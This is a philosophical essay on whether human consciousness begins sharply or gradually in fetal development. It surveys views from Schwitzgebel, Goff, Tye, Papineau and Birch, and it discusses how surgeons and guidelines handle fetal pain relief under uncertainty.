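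In the comments, a reader named Eric Thomson objected that even if we can't know what a cat's experiences are like, there may still be a fact about whether it has any. He considered a theory incomplete if it can't identify which creatures have experiences. Carruthers replied that this begs the question by assuming that experience is something beyond what a scientist could describe from the outside. Another reader asked about people we regard as conscious even though brain damage has left them unable to use language or introspect. Carruthers dismissed such judgements as mere intuitions, which have no authority without a theory of what the concept of consciousness refers to.

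Thomson is wrong if he means that Carruthers simply confuses ignorance with the absence of a fact. Carruthers's conclusion that there is no fact of the matter follows from the claims that consciousness is nothing more than broadcasting and that our concept of consciousness doesn't determine how much broadcasting is enough. But the conclusion is hard to accept about a two-year-old with an earache, and many people will take that as a reason to doubt that consciousness is nothing more than broadcasting. One can also think, as Schwitzgebel does, that all our experiences share an obvious property and that a two-year-old either clearly has it or clearly lacks it, even if other cases are difficult.

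Carruthers also says that broadcasting is all-or-nothing in human adults, because brain activity either crosses the threshold for ignition or doesn't. This would explain why our own experience seems to have no borderline cases. But Schwitzgebel cites experiments in which brain activity and people's responses were sometimes intermediate between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns, so the all-or-nothing claim is at best approximately true.

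The view still implies the kind of boundary in development that it seemed to avoid. If there is no fact about whether an infant is conscious, but it is a fact that an adult is, this must change as the child grows up. But a child's broadcasting system comes to resemble an adult's gradually, and our concept of consciousness doesn't specify how much resemblance is enough for there to be a fact, just as it doesn't specify how much is enough for consciousness. So even if the concept is all-or-nothing, there may be no exact time when a child first becomes determinately conscious.

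## A sharp start, consciousness in everything, or none at all

Someone may still find borderline consciousness impossible, even if the arguments against it are weak. That leaves three of Schwitzgebel's four options: consciousness starts at an exact moment in each life, it never starts because everything is conscious, or it never starts because nothing is.

### A start at which many things change

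Schwitzgebel describes the view that consciousness depends on something that changes gradually but still begins all at once, perhaps when one last connection forms in the brain. He compares this to water, which cools for a long time without changing much and then freezes, and to a weakened wooden beam, which bends a little more with each added kilogram and then snaps.

He points out that neither example is perfectly sharp, since freezing water and snapping beams pass quickly through intermediate states. The claim that a fetus can't be borderline conscious even for a millisecond requires a change with no intermediate states, and ordinary changes in neurons have them. In his view, only a jump at the quantum level would be sharp enough.

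Even if a very fast change would be enough, Schwitzgebel thinks this view faces a dilemma. Ice differs from water in many ways at once. You can cut a block out of ice, for example, or rest a coin on it. If consciousness arrives through this kind of change, then memory, attention, movement and brain activity should all change at the same moment. Researchers haven't seen this in fetuses or infants.

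The alternative is that consciousness begins suddenly while everything else stays nearly the same. Consciousness would then do almost nothing, and a fetus would behave, learn and respond just as it did a moment earlier. Schwitzgebel dislikes this view because it separates consciousness from the brain processes that are supposed to give rise to it and from the responses that researchers use as evidence of it. It also conflicts with the ordinary belief that experiences affect what people do.

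A defender of a sudden start could fairly reply that nobody has watched closely enough to see one. The existing recordings of fetuses' brains are snapshots, so they would miss a change that happened within an hour in the 27th week. Premature babies are easier to observe, but the judgement that they develop gradually is a general impression. The lack of an observed jump is therefore evidence against a dramatic start, but it doesn't rule one out. Birth is the most sudden candidate, but even birth takes far too long for anyone who allows no borderline cases of consciousness.

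Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, suggests that the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, normally switches consciousness on and off in the adult brain. Tye describes a woman with severe epilepsy whose brain a neuroscientist was probing with an electrode. Whenever the electrode stimulated her claustrum, she immediately stopped responding, though her eyes stayed open, and she recovered as soon as the stimulation stopped. Another patient is conscious without a working claustrum, which Tye compares to starting a car by hot-wiring it.

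Even if he is right, this switch, like ignition in a brain-wide workspace, is a feature of a fully developed brain. If a fetus has only a partly formed switch, we still have to ask whether consciousness can begin by degrees.

Schwitzgebel also considers a more modest kind of exact start, in which each of a series of properties requires a slightly larger workspace than the last, and exactly one of them is consciousness. We should expect to see signs of any important change at that size, and without such a change there is little reason to care about that property more than its neighbours. Epistemicists can accept an exact boundary where nothing important changes, since they think "bald" has one too. But it won't satisfy people who reject borderline consciousness because they think the first experience is a fundamental change.

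### A start from the smallest possible experience

The change would be easier to miss if the first experience were tiny. We can imagine a visual field shrinking to a grey dot, which then disappears. A fetus might go through something like this in reverse, beginning with a dot or a barely felt touch. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View. A creature with a speck of experience would behave almost exactly like one without any, just as a person with one penny can buy hardly more than a person with none. A perfectly sharp start would then have no large effects for researchers to look for.

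But it is hard to say what sort of creature would have only a speck of consciousness. Schwitzgebel begins with lizards. A lizard's eyes and brain process complicated scenes, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a dot. It would also be odd for it to be conscious without seeing anything. Ants and snails are simpler, but their senses still pick up a good deal, so the same argument applies. Chalmers extended this reasoning to the thermostat, which registers only whether it is too cold. So the defender must either accept that very simple things are conscious or find a creature with fairly rich senses and a single dot of experience. Higher-order theories have a similar problem, since it isn't clear what sort of animal would represent just one thing about itself, such as that it exists.

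A fetus builds its senses bit by bit, so it looks like a better candidate than a lizard for starting with the smallest possible experience. Perhaps the first few fibres to reach the touch area of the cortex produce one faint sensation of touch and nothing else. However, a fetus has been moving for months by the time those fibres arrive, and its cortical activity at around 24 weeks comes in bursts that involve many neurons. If one of those bursts is the first experience, there is no obvious reason why it should be the smallest possible.

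The defender can say that a brain needn't experience everything it processes, so a fetus might process a great deal unconsciously while feeling very little. This weakens Schwitzgebel's argument from rich senses, but the defender still has to explain why a small part of the processing is conscious and the rest isn't.

Bostrom's idea of fractional quantities of experience offers another possible solution, because the first experience could be rich in content but tiny in amount. It is unclear, though, what in a growing brain would determine the amount. The first experience could also have content somewhere between minimal and rich. Schwitzgebel thinks this compromise has the difficulties of both views, perhaps in a milder form.

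### Exact laws linking brain and experience

Dualists answer more directly that basic laws of nature fix exactly which physical conditions produce experience. Chalmers has defended basic laws linking the two. A tiny change in a fetus's brain could then bring a large change in experience, and nothing deeper than the law would explain it, just as nothing deeper might explain why opposite charges attract.

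This answer leaves one side of Schwitzgebel's dilemma unresolved. Goff (2024) explains in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* that many philosophers think every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. If so, a fetus's neurons would make it kick whether or not an experience had just been added, and the experience would have nothing left to cause. Some dualists accept this. Others deny that physical causes are always sufficient, but then they should expect the start of consciousness to make a detectable difference.

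Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, raises a different objection, about the physical side of these laws. He thinks it must be simple or unified enough to belong in a basic law, as mass and charge are, and must also match the states that go with human experience. He finds nothing that meets both conditions.

Schaffer uses the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for the brain state that goes with pain, though he knows the real state is more complicated. C-fibres are made of vast numbers of particles, and no known basic law involves anything made of so many. He compares a basic law that involved C-fibres with the old proposal that *measurement* makes a quantum system settle into a definite state. He says it is now widely acknowledged that measurement has no place in a basic law, and that nobody would take seriously a version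 in which "the presence of life" had this effect.

One could replace "C-fibres firing" with a list of every arrangement of particles that would count as C-fibres firing. Each item would be described in the language of physics, but the list would be enormous and its items would have little in common.

This creates an awkward choice about when consciousness begins. Suppose the law is that experience begins when working connections link the thalamus and the cortex. This law is short and makes sense, but "working connection" is vague, so it doesn't give an exact start. A law that lists arrangements of particles could give one, but it would be unlike any law physicists have found.

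Schaffer allows the dualist several possible replies. Basic laws might cover large-scale things after all, or there might be a separate law for every arrangement. Individual particles might have simple experiences, with further laws for combining them. Or physics might fundamentally be about information, with laws that link information to experience. He thinks each reply has a drawback. For instance, measures such as those in integrated information theory describe complicated patterns in many bits of information, so they would be no more basic than C-fibres even if bits were the basic units of the world.

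This makes exact laws unlikely, but it doesn't show they are impossible. The argument relies on what other basic laws are like, and a dualist already believes that consciousness is unlike everything else in physics. Still, someone who adopts such laws only to avoid borderline consciousness is making a large assumption to get an exact date.

### Goff's argument about a single particle

Goff once argued that dualists can't avoid laws of this exact and implausible kind unless they accept panpsychism. His argument is for people who became dualists because of zombies and similar thought experiments, and who also think that vagueness lies in language and not in the world. The first half aims to show that for them "conscious" can't be vague:

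1. The zombie argument works only if our concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is. Otherwise a physicalist could say that the concept picks out a brain state without telling us so.
2. If vagueness lies in language, a vague word has several possible exact meanings, and nobody has chosen between them.
3. If our concept reveals what consciousness is, and "conscious" is vague, we should be able to find its possible exact meanings just by thinking.
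4. The only ones we can find concern how a creature functions or behaves, and dualists deny that consciousness is a matter of function or behaviour.
5. So it is never vague whether something is conscious.

For the second half, Goff uses the biblical story in which God turns Lot's wife into a pillar of salt. Suppose God did it by slightly adjusting one particle at a time. Lot's wife was conscious at the beginning and, on the ordinary view, the salt at the end wasn't. If there are no borderline cases, a slight adjustment to one particle ended her consciousness.

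Goff thinks no basic law could work like this, and he explains why with a balloon. Suppose you found that a blue balloon turned pink whenever it was 42% one kind of elastic, 38% another and 20% a third, with its thickness and diameter correct to a tiny fraction of a millimetre. You would look for a deeper explanation rather than accept this as a basic law of the universe. A law on which a single particle could make the difference between a conscious human body and an unconscious one would need far more of these arbitrary details.

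The same reasoning applies to an egg that becomes a baby. A newborn of 3.5 kilograms contains roughly 3.5 × 10²⁶ atoms, so a developing body gains on average about 15 billion billion atoms every second of the pregnancy. Goff's dualist would have to say which atom's arrival started consciousness, so even naming the exact second would not be precise enough.

Goff concludes that none of the adjustments ended consciousness, so the pillar of salt is conscious too. God could also turn a rabbit into a table, so the table is conscious by the same argument, as is anything else large enough to see. Goff considers the reply that the salt isn't conscious because its particles don't make up a single thing. But then some adjustment must have stopped the particles from making up a thing, and an exact point for that is as hard to believe as one for consciousness. He doesn't extend the argument to single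 particles, because a law that required at least four particles for consciousness would be fairly simple, unlike one that depended on the last of seven billion.

If this is right, consciousness has no onset in pregnancy, and the fertilised egg is conscious, as is the dish in which a laboratory might keep it. But there are several ways to resist the argument. Physicalists can reject the first step, and epistemicists don't think vagueness comes from undecided language. Anyone who finds a strange law easier to believe than conscious salt can also accept the law and keep the ordinary opinion. Goff replies that common sense has no authority here. Physicists don't give up a theory because it would surprise the average person, and he thinks dualists have a better foundation in the certain knowledge of their own consciousness. This is a reasonable defence of strange conclusions, but it also helps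 the strange law a little, so Goff has to object to the law's lack of simplicity rather than its oddness.

The balloon also shows that he objects to arbitrary laws more than to exact ones. Some exact laws contain no arbitrary numbers. If consciousness belongs to whichever overlapping system has the most integrated information, one extra particle could make the whole conscious by raising its integrated information above that of its parts, just as one vote can decide an election although that voter has no special status in law. This is the best defense of an exact start, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to avoid panpsychism, because such a law implies that very simple systems have some experience.

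### Tye's sharp ingredient

Tye wants to keep consciousness sharp without making everything conscious. He thinks we know just by reflection that it can't have borderline cases, as we know that no surface can be red and green all over. Yet the physical things that might be consciousness all have fuzzy edges. If consciousness were Crick and Koch's 40-hertz rhythm, for example, then 40.0001 hertz would be as good a candidate as 40. Consciousness can't be identical with both, and nothing favours either one. A physicalist could insist on an exact range of frequencies, but would have to explain why a rhythm just outside it feels like nothing. Tye finds it equally hard to believe that something sharp and non-physical suddenly emerged from fuzzy physical conditions during evolution. He concludes that consciousness was there from the beginning, in the smallest parts of matter.

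Tye calls this basic ingredient consciousness*, with an asterisk. To be conscious, a state must have the ingredient and also represent something. An experience of red has consciousness* and represents red, and an experience of thirst has it and represents dryness in the mouth and throat. *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* quotes a passage from his 2021 book in which he says that quarks are "conscious* but not conscious", since they have the ingredient but represent nothing. Tye compares this with belief and desire. Believing that it is raining and wanting it to rain have the same content, so something else must make one state a belief and the other a desire. In the same way, he thinks, consciousness* makes a state that represents something an experience.

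On this view, all borderline cases come from the content of experience. It may be unsettled whether a dental patient feels pain or just pressure, but not whether the patient feels anything.

That leaves the question of how an ingredient in quarks gets into the states of a person. Tye says it transfers from the parts to the whole only when the parts are suitably arranged. Similarly, whether graceful dancers are graceful as a group depends on how they move in relation to one another. For consciousness*, the right arrangement is a state in a global workspace. A rock has no global workspace, so it isn't conscious, even though every particle in it has the ingredient.

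On Tye's theory, consciousness therefore still begins at some point in development. The particles of a fertilised egg already have consciousness*, as they did before they were part of the egg. But the developing human becomes conscious only when it first has a workspace state, so Tye has to work out when that happens, just as any other workspace theorist does.

Papineau objects that Tye's view still needs an arbitrary line. Tye rejects ordinary physicalism because no arrangement of particles provides a sharp point at which consciousness could begin. Yet he admits that it can be vague whether particles are arranged in the way his own view requires. It would then be arbitrary for one borderline arrangement to have consciousness* and a neighbouring one to lack it. Papineau can't see why this problem should defeat physicalism but not Tye's view.

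In his later paper, Tye answers that the transfer happens only when the condition is "definitely" met. He imagines a nightclub that admits only good-looking people. Someone who is borderline good-looking doesn't get in, so everyone is either inside or outside, even though "good-looking" is vague. On this view, a fetus or infant has no experience at all while its workspace is half built. Consciousness begins at the end of the borderline period, which could be much later than the first signs of a workspace if the workspace takes months to form.

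The nightclub has a sharp line because a doorman decides who gets in, even if he has no good reason for drawing the line there. Nothing in a fetus makes such a decision. "Definitely a workspace" also seems to have unclear edges, because there is no obvious second at which a growing network stops being a borderline workspace. Tye does regard the transfer as a law of nature, and a law could set a sharp line without a doorman. But it would have to set an exact line through large-scale arrangements of neurons, which Schaffer finds implausible and Tye hoped to avoid, so Papineau's objection stands.

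P. D. Magnus, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, found a similar problem with the ingredient. Suppose a box of particles from deep space lacks consciousness*, and someone swaps them into Magnus's body one electron at a time. One or two wouldn't make him unconscious. If all of them would, there must be either an arbitrary line or a borderline case on the way. Schwitzgebel suggested replies, such as that a single particle with the ingredient is enough, but he found them inelegant. As far as anyone knows, no fetus grows from particles like these, but the example shows that consciousness could still have borderline cases even if every particle either has the ingredient or lacks it.

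Both critics think Tye went wrong earlier, by trusting too much in the intuition that consciousness is sharp. In his 2021 book, Tye called our failure to conceive of borderline cases only "prima facie evidence" that there are none. Schwitzgebel thinks such an initial reason is too weak to justify positing a new basic property of matter.

### When conscious matter becomes one child

Other panpsychists say that particles do have experiences, though very simple ones. If so, the particles in a child's body have always had experiences. But a doctor who asks whether a fetus feels a needle is asking about the fetus as a whole.

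Goff illustrates the difference with what he calls micro-experiential zombies, physical duplicates of human beings in which every basic particle has experiences but the whole person has none. They seem as conceivable as ordinary zombies. Likewise, every particle in a fetus could have some experience while the fetus itself felt nothing. Panpsychists therefore need to explain how small experiences combine into one large one (the combination problem) and when this first happens in a life.

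They could say that every collection of particles is conscious. The egg would then be a subject of experience, and so would the egg together with the doctor's left shoe. Schwitzgebel estimates that each particle in a person's body would belong to so many conscious systems that the number would have about 10⁷⁹ digits. Consciousness would then not begin during development, but a baby would still differ from a shoe. Roelofs, who is sympathetic to this kind of view, uses the term "intelligent subject" for roughly the things that people ordinarily think of as conscious, and accepts that the term is vague. So a developing human would still have to become an intelligent subject, and might pass through borderline cases in doing so.

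Panpsychists who think that only some collections of particles are conscious need a rule for which ones. The rule could be a basic law, but Schaffer points out that a law combining particle experiences into human ones would be as complicated as a law linking brains to experience, because it would have to cover the same large and varied arrangements.

Goff's 2024 theory starts instead with the universe as a whole, which has a vast and meaningless experience but need not have any intelligence or plans. Under certain conditions, a new subject appears at a particular place and takes over some of the experience there. Goff compares this with a witch who gets headaches and passes each one to a passer-by, who then has the very same headache rather than a new one like it. A human subject takes over only the parts of the experience in its brain that match the brain's large-scale patterns of information,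 and gives them back when it stops being conscious, perhaps at death.

On this theory, a child would become a conscious subject when part of the universe's experience first became the child's own. Goff says that a law must specify "certain precise conditions" for this, and he leaves it to science to find them. So this version of panpsychism implies that a child's consciousness has an exact onset.

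The theory has an advantage over ordinary dualism. The experience in a fetus's brain has the same effects whether it belongs to the universe or to the fetus, so its owner can change without altering anything the fetus does. The theory therefore predicts a sharp start with no visible effects, while still giving experience a causal role. The drawback is that no scan or behavioural test could directly detect the change of owner.

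The theory also fits badly with Goff's earlier argument about Lot's wife. He now assumes that some large objects aren't conscious, because he thinks the theory's benefits justify the assumption. But if the conditions for a new subject are perfectly precise, a single particle could presumably make the difference between meeting them and not, and that consequence once led him to conclude that salt is conscious. He may have been right to change his mind, but if so, the argument about the single particle is weaker than he thought.

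Panpsychists could instead say that the point at which many subjects become one is vague. Schwitzgebel and Nelson take seriously the possibility that something could be indeterminate between being one conscious subject and seventeen. Every bit of experience in a developing brain could then determinately exist, and the only vagueness would be about which subject has it. This view is coherent, but it means that the child's consciousness has no exact start, and most people who ask when consciousness begins are asking about the child.

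### If nothing is conscious

Eliminativists don't have to say when phenomenal consciousness begins, because they deny that it exists. The best-known current version of this view is illusionism. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish think that "phenomenal consciousness" stands for simple, private, indescribable qualities that we know directly, and that nothing physical could have such qualities. Since they also think that everything is physical, they conclude that no one, whether fetus, baby or adult, is phenomenally conscious, although we seem to ourselves to be.

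Tye finds it difficult to take seriously the view that nothing is conscious, and most people, having felt pain, will agree. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, think the view is less shocking than it sounds. They point out that illusionists and ordinary physicalists agree about what the world contains and differ only over whether the word "conscious" applies to any of it.

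Brown and Papineau think it is unsettled whether "conscious" requires something non-physical, so people can choose to keep the word or drop it. They compare this with two older cases. When nineteenth-century scientists discovered that no fluid flows from hot things to cold ones, they decided that caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, did not exist. When astronomers discovered that stars aren't fixed to spheres that turn around the earth, they stopped believing in the spheres but still said that stars existed. Brown and Papineau argue that neither decision was forced. People could have said that caloric was a kind of motion, or that there had never been any stars, because nobody had needed to settle exactly what something had to be like to count as caloric or a star.

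Deciding for or against illusionism doesn't change anything in a fetus. An adult who says that a needle hurts is in some state that an adult in dreamless sleep isn't in, and we can still ask whether a fetus at 24 weeks is ever in a state of that kind. Brown and Papineau make a similar point about animals. Their argument doesn't make it indeterminate whether cats are conscious, because cats might qualify on any reasonable way of refining the word. It might be indeterminate whether shrimps qualify, but that would be a separate indeterminacy, and deciding for or against illusionism wouldn't remove it.

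Schwitzgebel calls the replacement "quasi-consciousness". It is whatever scientifically respectable property is present in the standard examples of experience, such as headaches and dreams, and missing from the standard examples of its absence. If several properties fit, it is the one most useful to science. Presumably a fertilised egg doesn't have this property and a talking child does, so quasi-consciousness has an onset, which is either sharp or vague.

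Illusionists also have to say when the illusion begins, and this could be much later. François Kammerer, for example, traces it to the part of the mind we use to understand minds. A baby might be in the state that adults call pain for months or years before it could form a mistaken idea of what that state was.

An exact start is harder to defend for quasi-consciousness than for consciousness. The main reason to expect one was the feeling that there is no middle ground between having some experience and having none, and an illusionist can treat that feeling as part of the illusion. Quasi-consciousness will be some pattern of brain activity or set of abilities, which probably develops by degrees. So anyone who denies that consciousness exists to avoid borderline cases will probably still face them, in the same fetus at the same age.

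## Acting when the start is uncertain or indeterminate

Doctors who operate on fetuses have to decide about pain relief even though nobody knows when consciousness begins. There may be a definite answer to whether a fetus will feel a needle, even if nobody knows it. Or the fetus may be a borderline case, with no determinate fact about whether it will. People tend to call both situations "uncertainty", but the usual way of reasoning about uncertainty works only when there is a fact to be uncertain about.

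### A 30% chance and a borderline case

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the needle would cause 100 units of harm if the fetus is conscious and none if it isn't. An injected painkiller would prevent the pain, but its own risks amount to 10 units of harm. If the surgeon thinks there is a 30% chance that the fetus is fully conscious and a 70% chance that it feels nothing, the injection prevents 30 units of harm on average and adds 10, so it is worth giving, as it would be at any chance above 10%.

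A perfect test for consciousness would raise the average benefit from 20 units to 27, because the surgeon could inject only the fetuses that feel pain.

Now suppose the surgeon knows, from the correct theory of consciousness and a complete record of the fetus's brain, that the fetus is borderline conscious. This gives the surgeon no probability to put into the calculation. It can't be 30%, because the surgeon no longer suspects that the fetus is determinately conscious, and 0% would treat the fetus like one that definitely feels nothing. A perfect test wouldn't help, because it would only confirm that the case is borderline.

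Degrees of truth don't settle how much a borderline case of pain should count. If it were 0.3 true that the fetus is in pain, it would take a further argument to show that this should count for 30 units, as a 30% chance does. Simon mentions the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's view that people shouldn't apply the ordinary rules of probability to borderline cases at all. Those rules do seem to give odd results there. If two unrelated events each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25%. But a man midway between tall and short, and midway between bald and hairy, doesn't seem only half as good a candidate for "tall and bald" as he is for "bald".

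Epistemicists would let the surgeon use a probability, since on their view there is still a fact to be uncertain about.

### Borderline moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Many people think that a fetus's moral status depends on whether it is conscious. Simon asks whether fetuses, fish and some patients with brain damage could have borderline moral status, and says this probably depends on whether they are borderline cases of consciousness. He argues that there are no such cases, which would rule out borderline moral status based on consciousness. Someone could still accept borderline moral status by basing moral status on something else that is vague.

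Borderline moral status differs from low moral status. If a fetus has a weak claim to protection, doctors owe it something, though less than they owe a baby. If its status is borderline, it is unsettled whether they owe it anything, and this doesn't tell them what to do. They could respond in several ways:

- They could count only determinate suffering, which would mean ignoring a fetus that falls just short of definite, severe pain.
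- They could treat every borderline case as if it were conscious, and accept the cost of many unnecessary injections.
- They could give borderline pain a reduced weight, such as half. This avoids a sudden jump in protection, but no study of the fetus could show that half is the right weight.
- They could consider each acceptable way of making "conscious" exact. On some of these, the injection does 90 units of good overall, and on the others it does 10 units of harm. It is then indeterminate which choice is better, but the surgeon could choose the one that can't go badly wrong, which is to inject.

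The last response seems the most reasonable in this example. Planning for the worst is often a poor way to handle uncertainty because it ignores how unlikely the worst may be, but a purely borderline case has no such probability to ignore. The surgeon is still choosing to adopt this rule, since nothing about the fetus requires it.

A real surgeon would face both uncertainty and indeterminacy. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the fetus is definitely conscious, a 50% chance that it definitely isn't, and a 20% chance that it is a borderline case. The injection then prevents 30 units of harm on average if borderline pain counts for nothing, and 50 if it counts in full. If the injection itself causes 10 units of harm, the surgeon should give it on either view, and if it causes 60, the surgeon shouldn't. The surgeon needs a view about borderline pain only if the injection causes between 30 and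 50 units of harm.

### How newborns came to receive anaesthesia

Operating on infants without pain relief was still common in the mid-1980s, even for open-heart surgery, according to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024) describes the case of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby. Surgeons cut open his chest and tied off an artery near his heart in an operation that lasted hours. The anaesthetist had given him Pavulon, a drug that paralyses patients but leaves them conscious. When his mother asked why, the anaesthetist said that Jeffrey had been too sick for powerful anaesthetics, and that nobody had shown her that premature babies feel pain. His mother described the operation in a letter in 1986 and campaigned for change.

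At Oxford, the anaesthetist K. J. S. Anand ran a randomised trial comparing light and deep anaesthesia in newborns. Under light anaesthesia, the babies' stress response was three to five times as large as an adult's, which was dangerous in itself. A 1987 review by Anand and Paul Hickey linked adequate anaesthesia with fewer complications and deaths. That year the main American societies of paediatricians and anaesthetists recommended anaesthesia and pain relief for newborns.

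Anand and Hickey said that their data didn't show whether newborns experience anything. Derbyshire (2026), in *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?*, agrees, but thinks that better survival was reason enough to treat the babies. Many doctors had withheld the drugs because they thought them too dangerous. The surgeon's calculation could favour treatment without any change in the estimated chance of pain, because the trials showed that treatment did more good than harm even if the babies felt nothing.

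### Current guidance for fetuses

Surgeons in the United States perform about 1,500 fetal operations a year, according to Dominsky and Solt. The main American guidance, *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #59* (Norton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2022), says that a fetus can't experience pain at the ages when surgeons usually operate, but still suggests giving it opioids during invasive surgery. By 18 to 20 weeks, injury causes a stress response that can reduce blood flow to the fetus, slow its heart and bring on premature labour. Opioids reduce this response, may prevent lasting harm and help keep the fetus still. The society reaffirmed the guidance in 2025.

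Professional bodies disagree about when pain becomes possible, although they mostly appeal to the same anatomy:

| Guidance | Position on fetal pain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (UK), 2010 | Impossible before 24 weeks | The cortex lacks the necessary connections |
| Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, 2022 | Unlikely before 28 weeks | The brain is too immature, and early reactions to injury aren't specific to pain |
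| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, current in August 2026 | Impossible until after at least 24 to 25 weeks | Pain needs a network of connections with the cortex |
| Norton and colleagues | Impossible when surgeons usually operate | Connections from the thalamus, present at about 25 weeks, are necessary but not sufficient |

Fitzgerald's slides, *RCOG update on fetal awareness* (2024), explain the British review in more detail. The reviewers considered when a fetus might first have even the most limited experience of pain, and drew much of their evidence from premature babies. In babies born before 28 weeks, a nappy change affected movement more than a heel prick did. At about 33 weeks, premature babies begin to show different facial expressions in response to a painful stimulus and a harmless touch. The slides also describe a shift at 30 to 31 weeks, when the senses start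 to drive activity in the cortex that had previously arisen within the brain.

This evidence shows that a grimace or a kick at 25 weeks isn't a reliable sign of pain. It gives less support to the claim that pain is unlikely at that age, because a baby could react the same way to a prick and a touch and still feel both. None of the changes in the slides happens at exactly 28 weeks.

Practice varies more than the guidance does. Thill cites anaesthetists who recommend fetal anaesthesia from 14 weeks, and others who recommend it for every invasive procedure at any age. But Birch mentions a review of published fetal operations that found fewer than half of the teams had tried to give the fetus pain relief directly. Some apparently relied on the mother's anaesthetic, which may not reach the fetus in a sufficient dose. Dominsky and Solt warn that drugs that paralyse the fetus don't relieve pain,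 and that a direct injection can puncture a blood vessel, slow the heart and, rarely, kill the fetus.

During an abortion, the usual medical reasons for giving a fetus painkillers don't apply, so the case for them depends much more on whether the fetus can feel pain. Norton and colleagues recommend against them, citing risk to the woman and a lack of evidence that the fetus benefits.

### Birch's proposal

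Birch wants people to take precautions without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness. His proposal resembles the precautionary principle in environmental policy. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* explains that, under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious damage.

Birch uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a creature a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to identify what might harm the creature and design precautions. For Birch, it is reckless or negligent to put a candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions are proportionate. He would ask panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts,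 to judge whether a measure is acceptable in principle, reduces the risk enough, goes no further than reasonably necessary, and fits with how society treats similar risks.

Birch counts human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, at about 12 weeks, without claiming that sentience begins then. He takes the date from Derbyshire and Bockmann's 2020 article because it was the earliest credible estimate he had found, and he would revise it if the evidence changed. For fetal surgery, he proposes that doctors always consider giving the fetus anaesthesia and pain relief directly, and that hospitals publish data on what they do. He treats the permissibility of abortion as a separate question.

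Birch criticises the argument in the 2010 British report that pain before 24 weeks was "not possible" because most pain researchers thought pain needed a cortex. He is right, since a majority can be wrong, and a small chance of severe pain may justify an easy precaution. He welcomes the 2022 review's softer wording but notes that it didn't mention the 2020 article, even though Derbyshire was in the working party.

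### Objections to taking precautions

Derbyshire argues that precaution works only when the harms of acting and not acting are clearly unequal. In fetal medicine they often aren't, because painkillers carry risks and extra steps in an operation can endanger the pregnant woman. This is a strong objection to a rule that doctors should always treat a fetus as if it could feel pain. It is weaker against Birch, who asks doctors only to consider pain relief. Dominsky and Solt draw on both Derbyshire and Birch when they recommend weighing the risks of each procedure separately. Sal-Sarria and colleagues go further than Birch and call managing pain during invasive procedures on fetuses and newborns an ethical imperative.

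Lakhany objects that Birch's framework can't both stay neutral between theories and guide action. Birch accepts that people can reasonably believe that all living things are conscious, yet his criteria exclude single cells because they require a kind of evidence that is irrelevant on that view. Without this requirement, fertilised eggs and all bacteria would be candidates for sentience, and the framework could no longer guide action. Birch could reply that nobody can design a precaution for an egg without knowing what would hurt it. That is a good practical reason to exclude eggs, but the framework still isn't neutral, because deciding what counts as evidence of sentience favours some theories.

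Another problem with relying on the earliest credible estimate is that it will tend to get earlier as more researchers publish estimates, even if the typical estimate stays the same. A single article can also greatly influence which date is used. Derbyshire now says a fetus is developed enough for a simple sort of pain by around 18 weeks, about six weeks later than the date Birch took from Derbyshire's earlier article. How serious these problems are depends largely on how strictly people apply Birch's requirement that estimates be credible and based on evidence.

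Birch allows that sentience may have no precise beginning, but he treats a being as a sentience candidate only if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient. This definition fits uncertainty better than indeterminacy. If everyone knew that a fetus was borderline sentient, there would be no realistic possibility that it was determinately sentient, and Birch's framework would need an extra rule about whether borderline cases count.

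### Cut-offs that mark no natural boundary

A cut-off can be reasonable even if nothing special happens in the fetus at that age. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the chance that a fetus feels pain is 5% at 18 weeks, 15% at 22 weeks and 45% at 26 weeks. If the pain would do 100 units of harm, a painkiller with an expected harm of 10 units is worth giving at 22 weeks but not at 18. A riskier one, with an expected harm of 40 units, is worth giving at 26 weeks but not at 22. The same beliefs about the fetus therefore justify different cut-offs for different drugs.

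If the start of consciousness is indeterminate, several dates may be equally defensible, but a hospital can still have good reason to choose one. Doctors can estimate gestational age but can't measure consciousness, and a shared rule helps them treat similar patients alike. Countries set a voting age for much the same reasons, even though people don't acquire political judgement on a particular birthday. A cut-off is misleading only if someone treats it as a discovery about when consciousness begins, for example by telling a patient that a fetus feels nothing the day before it reaches 24 weeks and may feel pain the day after.

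People can agree on a cut-off for different reasons. Around 1980, British and American committees both chose 14 days after fertilisation as the limit for research on human embryos. The Americans cited the end of implantation, while the British cited the primitive streak, a structure that appears at about day 15 and gives the embryo a head end and a foot end. Birch thinks the British argument is weak, but he says the rule has worked as a compromise between people with conflicting values. He thinks a considerably later limit would do if the only purpose were to avoid experiments on embryos that might be sentient.

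An age limit is useful only if people know the age, and slaughterhouses usually cannot tell exactly how far a cow's pregnancy has advanced. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing* records that experts assessing the slaughter of pregnant livestock in 2017 therefore discussed whether they needed a precise stage. They agreed to ask first whether there was any gestational age at which a fetus could be conscious.
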